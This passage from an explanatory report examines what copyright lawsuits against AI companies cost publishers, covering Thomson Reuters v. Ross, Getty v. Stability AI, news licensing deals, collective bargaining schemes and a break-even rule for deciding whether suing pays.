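A class action under section 1202 might suit them better, because it would not depend on registration. OpenAI used the same software to extract text from everyone's pages, so the question of whether it meant to remove copyright notices is largely the same for every member, which would help to get a class certified. But the claim is unproven, whereas the authors had a favourable ruling on piracy before they settled.

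So far, the news plaintiffs in the consolidated case have sued in their own names. That gives each publisher more control but doesn't help papers that haven't joined. A class action would pause the three-year limit on suing, even for papers unaware of the case. With a possible deadline only weeks away, the pause could help them even if the judge later refused to certify the class.

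## Thomson Reuters and Getty Images against smaller AI companies

Thomson Reuters and Getty Images could each afford to sue an AI company alone, and both sued companies far smaller than OpenAI or Microsoft. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which announced it was closing about seven months into the suit, four years before a judge ruled on fair use. Getty sued Stability AI, which stayed in business, won most of the London case and can now collect much of its legal bill from Getty.

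### How Ross Intelligence used Westlaw

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, sells lawyers access to Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw contains court opinions, which nobody owns, and headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. Ross Intelligence, which grew out of a student project at the University of Toronto in 2014, built a rival search engine that answered legal questions typed in ordinary English.

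To train its software, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, according to the appeal ruling by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

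Ross's product picked passages from about ten million judicial opinions and showed them to the user. Unlike a chatbot, it wrote nothing itself. Customers never saw a headnote in their results, so all the copying in dispute happened during training.

### Why Ross closed

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in Delaware in May 2020. That December, ROSS said it would switch off its service at the end of January. "Litigation is expensive", the founders wrote in the company's *Announcement* (2020). They said that the suit had stopped them from raising another round of investment and that they were running out of money.

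Ross's legal bills probably did not close the company, because its insurance covered them. The suit did more damage by putting off investors and possible buyers. A lawsuit can close a small company before it has spent much on lawyers, because a start-up that spends more than it earns needs new money every year or two, and few investors want a company that may owe unknown damages and lose the right to sell its only product.

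Ross raised $4.3 million in 2015 and $8.7 million in 2017, according to LawNext (2020). The Times spent more than that $13 million total in the first 15 months of its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

This is mostly the founders' own account, and they had reason to blame Thomson Reuters. They soon filed a counterclaim accusing it of using "anticompetitive tactics" to protect its dominance, according to Crowell & Moring's *The San Francisco start-up accuses the media giant of anticompetitive practices*. By then Ross had also gone three years without a big funding round, so it may already have been in trouble. But the suit very likely made it harder to find a rescuer.

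At a hearing in November 2020, Judge Leonard Stark asked Thomson Reuters's lawyer whether the company was "just completely speculating" that Ross had used its material, LawNext reported. The lawyer said copying was a "plausible inference". Ross announced its closure a month later, before Thomson Reuters had proved its claims.

### The rulings against Ross

Ross kept fighting in court with its insurer's money. In 2023 a new judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the two sides disputed the facts. He changed his mind on 11 February 2025, ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. This was the first US ruling on whether fair use covers AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Bibas sided with Ross on two of the four fair use factors,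 the nature of the work and the amount used. He sided with Thomson Reuters on the purpose of the use and the harm to the market, which he thought outweighed the other two, as Sterne Kessler explained.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Nearly a dozen outside briefs supported Ross, including some from law professors and technology groups (Law360). The court upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the Third Circuit's decision the first by a US appeals court on the question.

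Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's editorial work for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched.

It is unclear how much the ruling helps news publishers. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argued on behalf of copyright owners that the ruling is a bad sign for companies like OpenAI. But the court noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which gives OpenAI an easy way to distinguish the case. OpenAI can also argue that most people don't use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper. Judge Stein sits in a different circuit, so he doesn't have to follow the decision.

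The case still looks useful to the Times in one respect, because Ross lost even though its customers never saw the text it had copied. OpenAI's best statistics, on how rarely ChatGPT shows people copied text, would matter less to a judge who reasoned as the Third Circuit did.

Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. This objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize, but much less so for news articles, whose writers have far more choice about what to say and how.

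After more than six years, no court has awarded Thomson Reuters any damages, because the appeal covered only copyright and fair use. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, damages for 2,243 headnotes would total about $1.7 million. But Thomson Reuters registered the headnotes as part of Westlaw, so a judge might count them as far fewer works. Ross also no longer has a business to pay damages from, and its insurance may not cover them.

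Thomson Reuters has therefore probably spent more on the case than it will ever collect. It may still think the money was well spent, because it no longer has to compete with Ross and has a precedent to use against other companies that train rival products on Westlaw.

### What Getty spent

Getty Images licenses photographs to publishers, advertisers and other businesses. In early 2023 it sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in England and the United States. In the US complaint, Getty accused Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs (Fortune, 2023).

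In May 2025, shortly before the London trial, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told CNBC that the company was spending "millions and millions of dollars in one court case". He called Getty's case "very strong", according to Entrepreneur's *‘Extraordinarily Expensive’*. But TechSpot's *Getty Images CEO warns it can't afford to fight every AI copyright* quotes him as saying that the courts were so expensive that Getty could not pursue even one week's infringements. Sulzberger made a similar complaint a year later, on behalf of publishers with far less money than Getty.

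Getty doesn't report its AI legal costs on a separate line, as the Times does, so its accounts give only hints:

- In the second quarter of 2025, which included the trial, its professional fees rose by $6.5 million from a year earlier. Getty Images attributed this mainly to AI litigation and higher audit fees.
- In the third quarter, the Stability litigation accounted for about $1 million of the rise in its overheads, as Getty Images (2025) told investors.

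The accounts include a "loss on litigation" line, which grew by about $80 million in 2025. That increase relates to investors' suits over warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and not to AI, according to Getty Images (2026).

Getty and Stability had each spent over £7 million on the London case by mid-December 2025, according to figures disclosed in court and reported in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). That is about $9 million at $1.30 to the pound, the rate Getty used in its forecasts for the year. The Times had spent $24.1 million by the end of 2025 without reaching a trial. Getty's London case was cheaper partly because it did not involve fair use, which will come up in the US suit.

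Getty also has much less money to spare than the Times. Its 2025 revenue was $981.3 million, about a third of the Times's. It ended the year with $90.2 million in cash and $2.7 billion of debt, some of it taken on for a planned merger with its rival Shutterstock.

### What Getty won and lost in London

Getty's most important claim was that Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. To win this claim in London, Getty had to show that the training took place in the UK. Peters said the evidence Stability handed over gave clear signs that it had used Getty's pictures, but not that it had done so in the UK (Getty Images' *GETY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). Getty dropped the training claim, along with one about the images Stable Diffusion produced. According to Hogan Lovells, this also ended a claim about copying from Getty's database, which depended on the other two.

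Peters later told investors that Getty had dropped the training claim "ahead of trial". But the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, said in a ruling on the form of the final order that Getty had pursued the abandoned claims until closing submissions, "at vast expense" and after substantial cross-examination (Smith, 2025). In a letter of 20 June 2025, Getty itself said the decision to drop them reflected "the impact of oral evidence". Getty had therefore paid to litigate the claims through most of the trial, and the judge never had to rule on them.

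The judge decided the remaining claims on 4 November 2025. One was secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" (Popple and Acton, 2026). Getty argued that Stable Diffusion itself was such a copy, even if the model did not contain the photographs. The judge accepted that software can count as an article but rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy.

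Getty partly won its trade mark claim because old versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks. CMS described these as isolated cases. Stability promised not to make those versions available again, and Getty can seek damages over them. But the judge called her findings for Getty "historic and extremely limited in scope".

Getty Images (2025) called the judgment "a significant win for intellectual property owners", but the headline *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) was more accurate. In the same statement, Getty complained that it had spent millions of pounds on a single AI company and still had to pursue that company elsewhere. It asked governments to make AI companies disclose more about their training. Such disclosure would have helped Getty, which spent much of the money finding out what Stability had copied and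 where.

### The English costs rule

In English courts, unlike American ones, the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. The judge can adjust this when each side has won something, as Smith (2025) did in the costs judgment in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*.

Getty argued that it was the overall winner because Stability would have to pay it damages, but the judge disagreed. Getty accepted that, even on its own argument, it would owe Stability money once the court offset the two sides' costs.

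| Getty's claim | Result | Who pays the costs of that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Copying photographs for training | Abandoned, then dismissed | Getty |
| Images that Stable Diffusion produced | Abandoned, then dismissed | Getty |
| Copying from Getty's database | Abandoned, then dismissed | Getty |
| Secondary copyright infringement | Lost, with permission to appeal | Getty |
| Trade marks | Won in part | Stability pays its own costs and 75% of Getty's |

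The judge estimated that the trade mark claim accounted for 17.5% of the costs of the case. She deducted that share from Stability's costs because Stability had mostly lost on that claim. She then deducted about another 13% to cover three-quarters of Getty's costs on the same claim. Getty had to pay the remaining 69.4% of Stability's costs.

The court ordered Getty to pay £4,395,656.89 before it had settled the exact total, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. That was about three-quarters of Getty's free cash flow for the last quarter of 2025. Including its own costs of over £7 million, the London case had cost Getty at least £11.4 million, or about $15 million, before the appeal.

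The abandoned claims increased the costs. Smith cited the number of issues, the "unprecedented levels of case management" and Getty's frequent changes to its case as likely reasons Stability exceeded its court-approved budget. A rich claimant in England can afford to try several arguments at once, but it may have to pay both sides' lawyers for the ones that fail.

The rule would help a small publisher with a strong claim, which could expect to recover most of its costs. It would also make a doubtful claim much riskier, because a contingency fee protects the publisher from its own legal bill but not from the other side's. A newspaper with 50 employees could hardly survive an order to pay £4.4 million.

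### Getty's appeal and its US suit

Smith let Getty appeal on secondary infringement because the point was "both novel and important", but she refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad on copyrighted work without permission could be liable for distributing the model in the UK, according to CMS. Getty would also have good grounds to ask for a better costs order. But a win would not revive the training claim, which Getty can now pursue only in the United States.

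Getty's US suit has moved slowly. Getty first sued in Delaware, then refiled in California because of delays. In November 2025, almost three years after the original complaint, the California court was still considering motions. Getty plans to rely on the London judge's finding that Stability trained on its photographs, so its spending in London may help it in California, but it will have to pay a second set of lawyers to argue about fair use.

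### How far the money decided either case

The cost of a lawsuit can defeat a small defendant as well as a small plaintiff. Ross's insurance was good enough for it to fight for six years, but it still could not keep its business open. Stability found over £7 million for its defence and stayed in business long enough to win.

Even after Getty's payment, Stability will have spent at least £2 million of its own money on the London case. It also has to defend the California case, and in July 2026 the car photography company Evox Productions sued it and two other AI companies over at least 100,000 pictures (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). Each new lawsuit adds legal costs, so a company may run short of money even if it keeps winning.

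The English costs rule would not have saved Ross. Its insurer was already paying the lawyers, and investors would still have faced years of waiting for a result. Ross also lost, so under that rule it would have owed Thomson Reuters's costs.

The pressure that closed Ross early would have closed it even if Thomson Reuters's claim had been bad, so Ross's later loss in court does not show that the closure did no harm. Even if Ross had won, its founders could not have reopened it in 2026 with the customers and staff they had in 2020. The Times is unlikely to force OpenAI or Microsoft to close, though its suit against Perplexity might put more strain on a smaller company.

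Money helped Thomson Reuters win mainly by paying for time and evidence. The company began with a suspicion and needed discovery to compare its headnotes with Ross's training memos. It could also afford to continue after Bibas largely denied its request for summary judgment in 2023. A small publisher might have had to settle or give up at either point. But Thomson Reuters won because Ross had copied its work to build a direct competitor, and a better-funded plaintiff without those facts could easily have lost.

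Getty could pay for evidence too, and it persuaded the judge that Stability had trained on its photographs. It still lost on copyright, because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK and the judge read the law on infringing copies more narrowly than Getty did. More money would not have changed where Stability trained its model. Getty did not drop the training claim before the trial, although Peters told investors it had. Doing so might have saved some of its £11.4 million.

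## Publishers that sold licences instead of suing, or as well

By the time Sulzberger spoke in Marseille, news publishers had signed 146 deals with AI companies in three years and filed 23 lawsuits. The count comes from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, and Suárez cites it in *A. G. Sulzberger on why publishers should fight AI companies (and how)* (2026). A licence pays the publisher whether or not fair use covers AI training, and negotiating one costs a tiny fraction of what the Times has spent in court. That would suit publishers that can't afford to sue, but AI companies have mostly offered licences to large publishers, many of which could also pay for a lawsuit.

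### What the Tow Center counts

The Tow Center's *AI Deals and Disputes Tracker* (2025), which the centre updates every month, lists lawsuits, deals and grants that have become public. It can't include contracts that both sides keep secret, so the true number of deals is probably higher.

The ratio of about six deals to one lawsuit still exaggerates how much publishers prefer deals, because the suit on behalf of nearly 400 local papers counts as one lawsuit. Deals usually cover fewer titles. An earlier tracker, *Platforms and Publishers* (2025), listed 100 deals covering 704 news brands, or about seven each. The total also depends on what counts as a deal. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) found only 48 with news publishers at around the time the Tow Center had counted 146.

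Many publishers both sell licences and sue. Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in 2025 that USA Today Co. had licensed its work to Perplexity and agreed to be one of the first sellers in Microsoft's content marketplace. In October 2026 the company sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, according to CJR's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. The same month, Canadian publishers sued Anthropic, and Google signed up more than 400 publications to a programme that pays for content to develop AI features.

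### The Times's licence to Amazon

The Times has sold one AI licence, to Amazon, announced in May 2025, 17 months after it sued OpenAI. Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts of Times articles in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, and can train its AI models on the articles (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Amazon therefore pays for the two main things that the Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of doing for free.

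Amazon pays the Times between $20 million and $25 million a year for its licence, according to CJR. That would more than cover the $13.3 million the Times spent on AI litigation in 2025. If the payments began when the deal was announced, Amazon will have paid between $32 million and $40 million by the end of 2026. The Times will have spent about $40 million on the litigation between the start of 2024 and then, so Amazon's payments may cover nearly all of it.

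That makes the suits even easier for the Times to afford, but it doesn't help a newspaper without a licence. The Times has also kept suing, and by early November 2026 it had joined other US newspapers in a suit against the web browser maker Brave Software, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

By Sulzberger's figures for 2025, Amazon's annual fee would pay for about four days of the Times's journalism, or between $40 and $50 for each new article, photo, video or podcast. Sulzberger put the archive at 20 million works. If the licence covers all of them, Amazon is paying roughly a dollar a year for each.

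### What other publishers get

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, has signed some of the largest licensing deals whose prices have been reported. The Journal reported in May 2024 that News Corp's contract with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That total included credits for OpenAI's technology, which are worth less than cash to a company that would not otherwise have bought as much of it.

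| Deal | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million over five years, partly in credits | The Wall Street Journal |
| The Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Reports cited by CJR |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Tobitt |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of The Times of India, and OpenAI, 2026 | About $5 million a year | The trade site E4m, cited by Tobitt |
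| Indian Express Group and OpenAI, 2026 | About $3 million a year | The trade site E4m, cited by Tobitt |

These figures come from press reports rather than published contracts, and some are maximums. Publishers' accounts contain only indirect evidence of licensing income. News Corp said that extra licensing revenue and the World Cup had helped its news division in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 5% to $574 million, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). That is an increase of about $27 million. A quarter of Meta's maximum annual payment would be $12.5 million, so the Meta deal could explain nearly half of the growth if the payments had started by then.

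Even on these figures, AI licence fees are a small part of a large publisher's income. News Corp's two deals together would bring in at most about $100 million a year, or 1.1% of its $9.03 billion revenue. Amazon's fee is between 0.7% and 0.9% of the Times's revenue.

Two more large deals became public in November 2026. Anthropic signed with the Associated Press, the first time it had paid a news publisher, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Roger Lynch, the former chief executive of Condé Nast, disclosed that the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker has signed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

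The amounts are clearer for two schemes that are not ordinary licences. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million in 2025 to share among publishers whose work people use through its browser, CJR reported. OpenAI's charitable foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, 29 of them journalism organisations. The average grant was about $307,000, a useful sum for a small newsroom. But a grant doesn't entitle the recipient to another, and OpenAI can make one without accepting that it owes publishers anything.

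### Who gets an offer, and how long the money lasts

A publisher that signs a licence avoids most of the trouble the Times has had in its lawsuit. It doesn't have to search OpenAI's datasets, explain its employees' old messages or wait years for a judge to rule.

Few publishers have the option of selling a licence. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI seems to sign about one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a few more. One deal per country makes sense for OpenAI because several newspapers usually cover the same big stories, so once it has licensed one, the others add much less. This reasoning is weaker for local news, where only one paper may cover the council, but an AI company loses very little if its chatbot lacks that coverage.

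In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, Sulzberger said that AI companies had offered nothing to many smaller organisations whose work they had used. He also said that even large publishers bargain from a weak position because the AI companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless". A publisher that turns down an offer keeps its right to sue, but if it can't afford a lawsuit, the AI company has little reason to raise the offer.

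The large deals may also be drying up. A publishing executive at an industry meeting in London said that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, according to Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*. Pachal also cited a media consultant, Katya Gorchinskaya, who considers the market for deals with the makers of AI models effectively closed. That seems too strong, since Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed news publishers in the autumn of 2026. But Google's 400 publications may belong to far fewer companies. (Reach, which signed with Google, owns dozens of British local papers.)

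Licensing deals also expire, and Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI, from December 2023, should be close to its end. A publisher that relied on income from an AI licence to hire reporters could have to let them go if the AI company doesn't renew.

AI companies have also changed what they pay for. Media and the Machine counted two deals in 2023 that gave an AI company live access to new articles or required it to credit them, then 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) likewise found that training was becoming less common in the contracts. An AI company that has already trained on a newspaper's archive doesn't need to buy it again, but it does need new articles as they are published. Licences therefore probably depend less on the fair use ruling over training and more on whether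 publishers can keep AI companies' bots off their sites.

Blocking bots costs far less than suing, but it doesn't work very well. People Inc., which publishes People and Investopedia, told Pachal that tens of thousands of bots try to copy its sites every day and that it lets in 38. Sulzberger cited a study finding that about 30% of AI bots' scraping ignored the site's explicit restrictions. Some of the text reaches AI developers through brokers, which copy web pages and sell access to them. One broker, Exa, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. According to a caption in Pachal's *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), the brokers' business is worth about $1 billion, and very little of that money reaches newsrooms.

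Several companies now let publishers charge for each use of their work. TollBit, which asks bot operators to pay for access to sites, says its software is on more than 7,000 of them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began a trial in July 2026 that pays publishers when an AI company uses their work in an answer.

Any site can join schemes like these, but the money may be trivial. If AI companies fetched each of the small-town paper's 500 articles 1,000 times and paid Exa's price, the paper would earn $500, about what it would have cost to register the articles. If they paid that price only for pages used in an answer, the paper might earn about $75, because a study that Pachal cites found that ChatGPT uses only 15% of the pages it retrieves. A real scheme would presumably charge more for a page used in an answer, but it would have to charge hundreds of times more to pay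 for a reporter.

Most publishers don't expect much. The Reuters Institute asked hundreds of media managers how much they thought they would earn from AI companies in three years' time, and Suárez gives the answers:

- None expected licensing to be their main source of income.
- 20% expected it to be a significant source.
- 49% expected it to be a minor one.
- 20% expected nothing at all.

The pessimists look right. News Corp and the Times have some of the best deals in the industry, yet earn only about 1% of their revenue from them. Visits from Google to publishers' sites have fallen by 33% worldwide, according to Reuters Institute research cited in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). For a site that depends on advertising, a licence worth 1% of revenue would not come close to making up for losing a third of its search traffic.

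### How a licence affects a lawsuit

Licences can help publishers in court, even those that have sold none, because they are evidence of a market that unpaid copying could harm. The appeals court above Stein counted lost licence fees in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. It ruled that way partly because publishers had already set up a workable way for companies to pay for such copies. But it said courts should count lost fees only from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

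Each new deal makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that no licensing market exists for news. Amazon's licence is especially useful to the Times because it covers training, the use OpenAI most needs to show it doesn't have to pay for. OpenAI has also signed about 20 deals itself. Sulzberger complained that AI companies publicise these contracts while telling courts and legislators that they don't have to pay anybody.

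OpenAI can reasonably reply that a company may pay for a reliable feed of new articles, for the right to show a newspaper's name, or to avoid being sued, without accepting that it needs permission to train. The shift towards deals for live access helps OpenAI, because those deals show a market for something other than training.

The argument about lost fees is also circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if the AI company needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. Both California judges who ruled for AI companies in June 2025 refused to count lost fees for training licences, for roughly that reason. Stein has to follow the Texaco decision but not theirs, so the publishers have a better chance with this argument in New York.

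A licence can also weaken the publisher's own lawsuit. If the Times wins, OpenAI could cite Amazon's fee as evidence of the Times's loss from the copying, and ask for damages near the bottom of the range. Amazon's licence could also make it harder for the Times to get a court order against the copying. Judges are more willing to grant one when money can't repair the harm, and the Times has already accepted money from Amazon for much the same use of its work.

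These risks are probably worth taking for a publisher with an offer like Amazon's. They would matter more to a publisher that accepted a very low price because it needed the cash. That price could count against it in a later suit, and other AI companies could base their opening offers on it.

### Do lawsuits raise the price of licences?

If suits by rich publishers push up licence fees, the Times's spending helps newspapers that could never afford to sue. The law firm Jones Walker says that litigation is driving deals for training content. That is plausible, but suits could easily lead to more deals without raising the fees.

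One way to test whether lawsuits raised licence prices would be to compare what similar publishers got from the same AI company before and after it faced a serious suit. Internal messages in which executives agreed to pay more because they feared a lawsuit would be stronger evidence. But the contracts are private, and AI companies' need for fresh news has grown over the same years, which could have raised prices without any lawsuits.

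OpenAI signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, before any of the American news publishers in the consolidated case had sued it. This suggests that publishers did not need to sue to get a deal, although OpenAI was already facing suits from authors and may have expected news publishers to sue too.

The later suits did not lead OpenAI to sign many new contracts either. It had deals with nearly 20 media groups in December 2025, by CJR's count, and around 20 in October 2026, by Tobitt's, although dozens more publishers sued it in between. With a ruling on fair use only months away, OpenAI may prefer to wait until it knows whether it has to pay.

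Meta is a better test of whether legal risk drives these deals, because its win against the book authors in June 2025 should have reduced its fear of being sued over training. Yet Meta approached several large publishers a few months later, and then signed News Corp for up to $50 million a year. Legal risk may still have been a factor, since Judge Chhabria said in that case that other plaintiffs with better evidence could win. But Meta's behaviour suggests that it mainly wanted access to news for its products.

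Ehsan connects Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press to election night. The Associated Press counts votes across the United States, and a chatbot needs a reliable count to answer questions about results. One could argue that Anthropic was instead trying to reduce its legal risk, because the deal came within weeks of the Canadian publishers' suit and Anthropic's filing to go public.

In the clearest example of a suit ending in a licence, the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI and later settled by signing an agreement with it, according to Tobitt. OpenAI also signed deals with India's two largest newspaper groups after several major Indian publishers had sued it. A suit can evidently get an AI company to negotiate, but that doesn't mean Folha got a better price than it would have without suing, and whatever it gained has to cover its legal costs.

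Lawsuits have probably produced a few deals, but there is little sign so far that they have raised the price of licences. A ruling from Stein could change that quickly. If he rejects OpenAI's fair use defence, every publisher with a registered archive will have a stronger claim to sell, and those whose contracts are about to expire will benefit first. If he accepts it, OpenAI will have no legal reason to pay for training and can offer less. A settlement is also rumoured, and Rob Kelly, who compiled the 99 deals, told The Media Copilot why OpenAI may agree to one with the Times. A settlement would help other publishers much less if the price stayed secret.

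### Bargaining together

Publishers that no AI company has offered a deal can try to sell a licence jointly. This would save AI companies from negotiating separately with thousands of small newspapers, and would make it harder for them to sign only the biggest publisher in each country.

The best-known group is SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, which the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, after the Times and more than 40 others joined. Some members are very small, such as Blog Preston, an independent news site in the north of England (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*). The owner of the Daily Mail joined SPUR's board in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

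SPUR is developing common technical standards, including ways to track how AI companies use articles, and a framework that publishers can use in their own negotiations. It doesn't sell licences, and its members remain free to make separate deals. Owen quotes a description of it as the "NATO of news", which overstates how closely its members are bound together. Better tracking could help Blog Preston, since a small publisher can't charge for uses it doesn't know about, but Blog Preston would still have to find a buyer.

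The RSL Collective, which launched in September 2025, wants to sell AI companies one licence covering all its members and divide the money among them. It had about 1,500 members in the first half of 2026, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, but its licensing plan was not yet active, according to the Reuters Institute. American publishers must organise such schemes carefully, because competitors who agree on a price can break antitrust law.

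Yahoo became the first buyer under another collective scheme in November 2026 (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). The scheme weights payments by how the AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher, so checking a fact against an article may earn less than other uses. That seems fair, but it may not suit local papers, whose stories few people ask chatbots about, and musicians have made a similar complaint about Spotify for years.

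Denmark has tried the most complete form of collective bargaining. Nearly all of its news publishers, including the public broadcaster, negotiate with technology companies through the DPCMO, a body they set up in 2021. A small newspaper therefore has the same negotiators as the largest one. The DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines covering snippets in search results, but it is still arguing with Google about the final price.

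The Danish group has done much worse with chatbot makers. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute that they trained on Danish articles, but will not pay for them. No Danish publisher had a deal with OpenAI, although many publishers elsewhere in Europe did. The largest Danish newspapers may well have given up a licence by staying with the group, since OpenAI would have been most likely to approach them.

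The DPCMO invited OpenAI to mediation or arbitration, and has now sued it. Rønde said many of the companies the DPCMO approached declined to take part. Denmark's publishers are now paying for a lawsuit, but they can split the cost among nearly the whole industry.

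## When a lawsuit is worth its cost, and to whom

For a publisher thinking of suing an AI company, the financial decision comes down to one inequality. Suing pays if

p × (A + G) > C + L

- p is the chance of winning, appeals included.
- A is the award.
- G is the extra licence income a win would bring, from the defendant and from other AI companies.
- C is the legal cost still to come.
- L is what a licence would have brought if the publisher had not sued.

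C leaves out money already spent, because dropping the suit wouldn't recover it. Most lawsuits settle rather than end in a win or a loss, but the rule is still useful because both sides base a settlement on their guesses about p and A.

The rule leaves out the risk of having to pay the other side's legal fees, which is probably small here. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016), the Supreme Court told judges deciding whether to award legal fees in copyright cases to give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable. The law on AI and fair use is unsettled enough that either side can argue its position was reasonable, so a publisher that wins also can't count on OpenAI paying its legal fees.

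### Working through the numbers

The Times had spent roughly $36 million by the end of September 2026. A publisher that expected the same bill and was certain to win would need about 48,000 registered works to recover it at the statutory minimum of $750 per work. At even odds, it would need 96,000 to expect to break even. A newspaper that publishes ten articles a day takes 13 years to produce 48,000. A small-town paper with 500 registered articles could claim $375,000 at the minimum rate, about 1% of the bill.

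The table applies the rule to the Times and to that paper. It assumes that a trial and appeal would cost the Times another $60 million, and that OpenAI would have paid the Times $250 million for a licence if it had not sued, the reported size of News Corp's contract. The small paper has no licence offer to lose. It would spend $20 million if it sued alone, or $10,000 of staff time if it joined many other plaintiffs, whose lawyers would take a third of the award.

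| Plaintiff | Award plus new licence income | Remaining cost plus lost licence | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, $750 per article | $4.5 billion | $310 million | 7% |
| The Times, $750 per issue | $26 million | $310 million | Suing can't pay |
| The Times, $750 per issue, plus $500 million in new licences | $526 million | $310 million | 59% |
| Small paper suing alone | $375,000 | $20 million | Suing can't pay |
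| Small paper in a large group | $250,000 | $10,000 | 4% |

The small paper has the same articles and legal argument in both of its rows. Sharing the fixed costs turns a hopeless suit into one worth joining even with a low chance of winning, provided the group's combined claim is large enough to attract a law firm.

For the local papers that can sue only over missing bylines, the potential award (A) is large, but the chance of winning it (p) is in doubt. At $2,500 each, 100,000 articles come to $250 million, so even a one-in-ten chance is worth $25 million. But OpenAI says its software lost the copyright notices as a side effect of extracting readable text. PPC Land reported that OpenAI cites *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 decision of the appeals court above Judge Stein, to argue that uniform processing of this kind doesn't prove intent. OpenAI's expert also concluded that a user would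 have recognised the source in 63 of the 68 alleged copies found in ChatGPT's logs.

The size of the likely award, L, matters most to someone who already has a settlement offer. Some authors opted out of the Anthropic settlement, giving up about $3,000 a book, and sued several AI companies for the $150,000 maximum. In their complaint, they called the settlement "a tiny fraction" of that maximum, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*. If their lawyers take a third, an author who wins $150,000 from Anthropic keeps $100,000, so a 3% chance of winning is enough to justify opting out. If the award were $30,000, the maximum for infringement that isn't wilful, the author would need a 15% chance. If it were $750, the author would keep $500 and would have done better to settle. These authors are therefore betting mainly on how much a jury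 would award.

### One award per article or one per issue

The five news plaintiffs claim that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed 10.8 million works. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. If the court counts only the 6.3 million works that the plaintiffs' experts found in the training data, the minimum drops to $4.7 billion. In October OpenAI disputed the ownership and registration of millions of the articles and argued against counting each article separately, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

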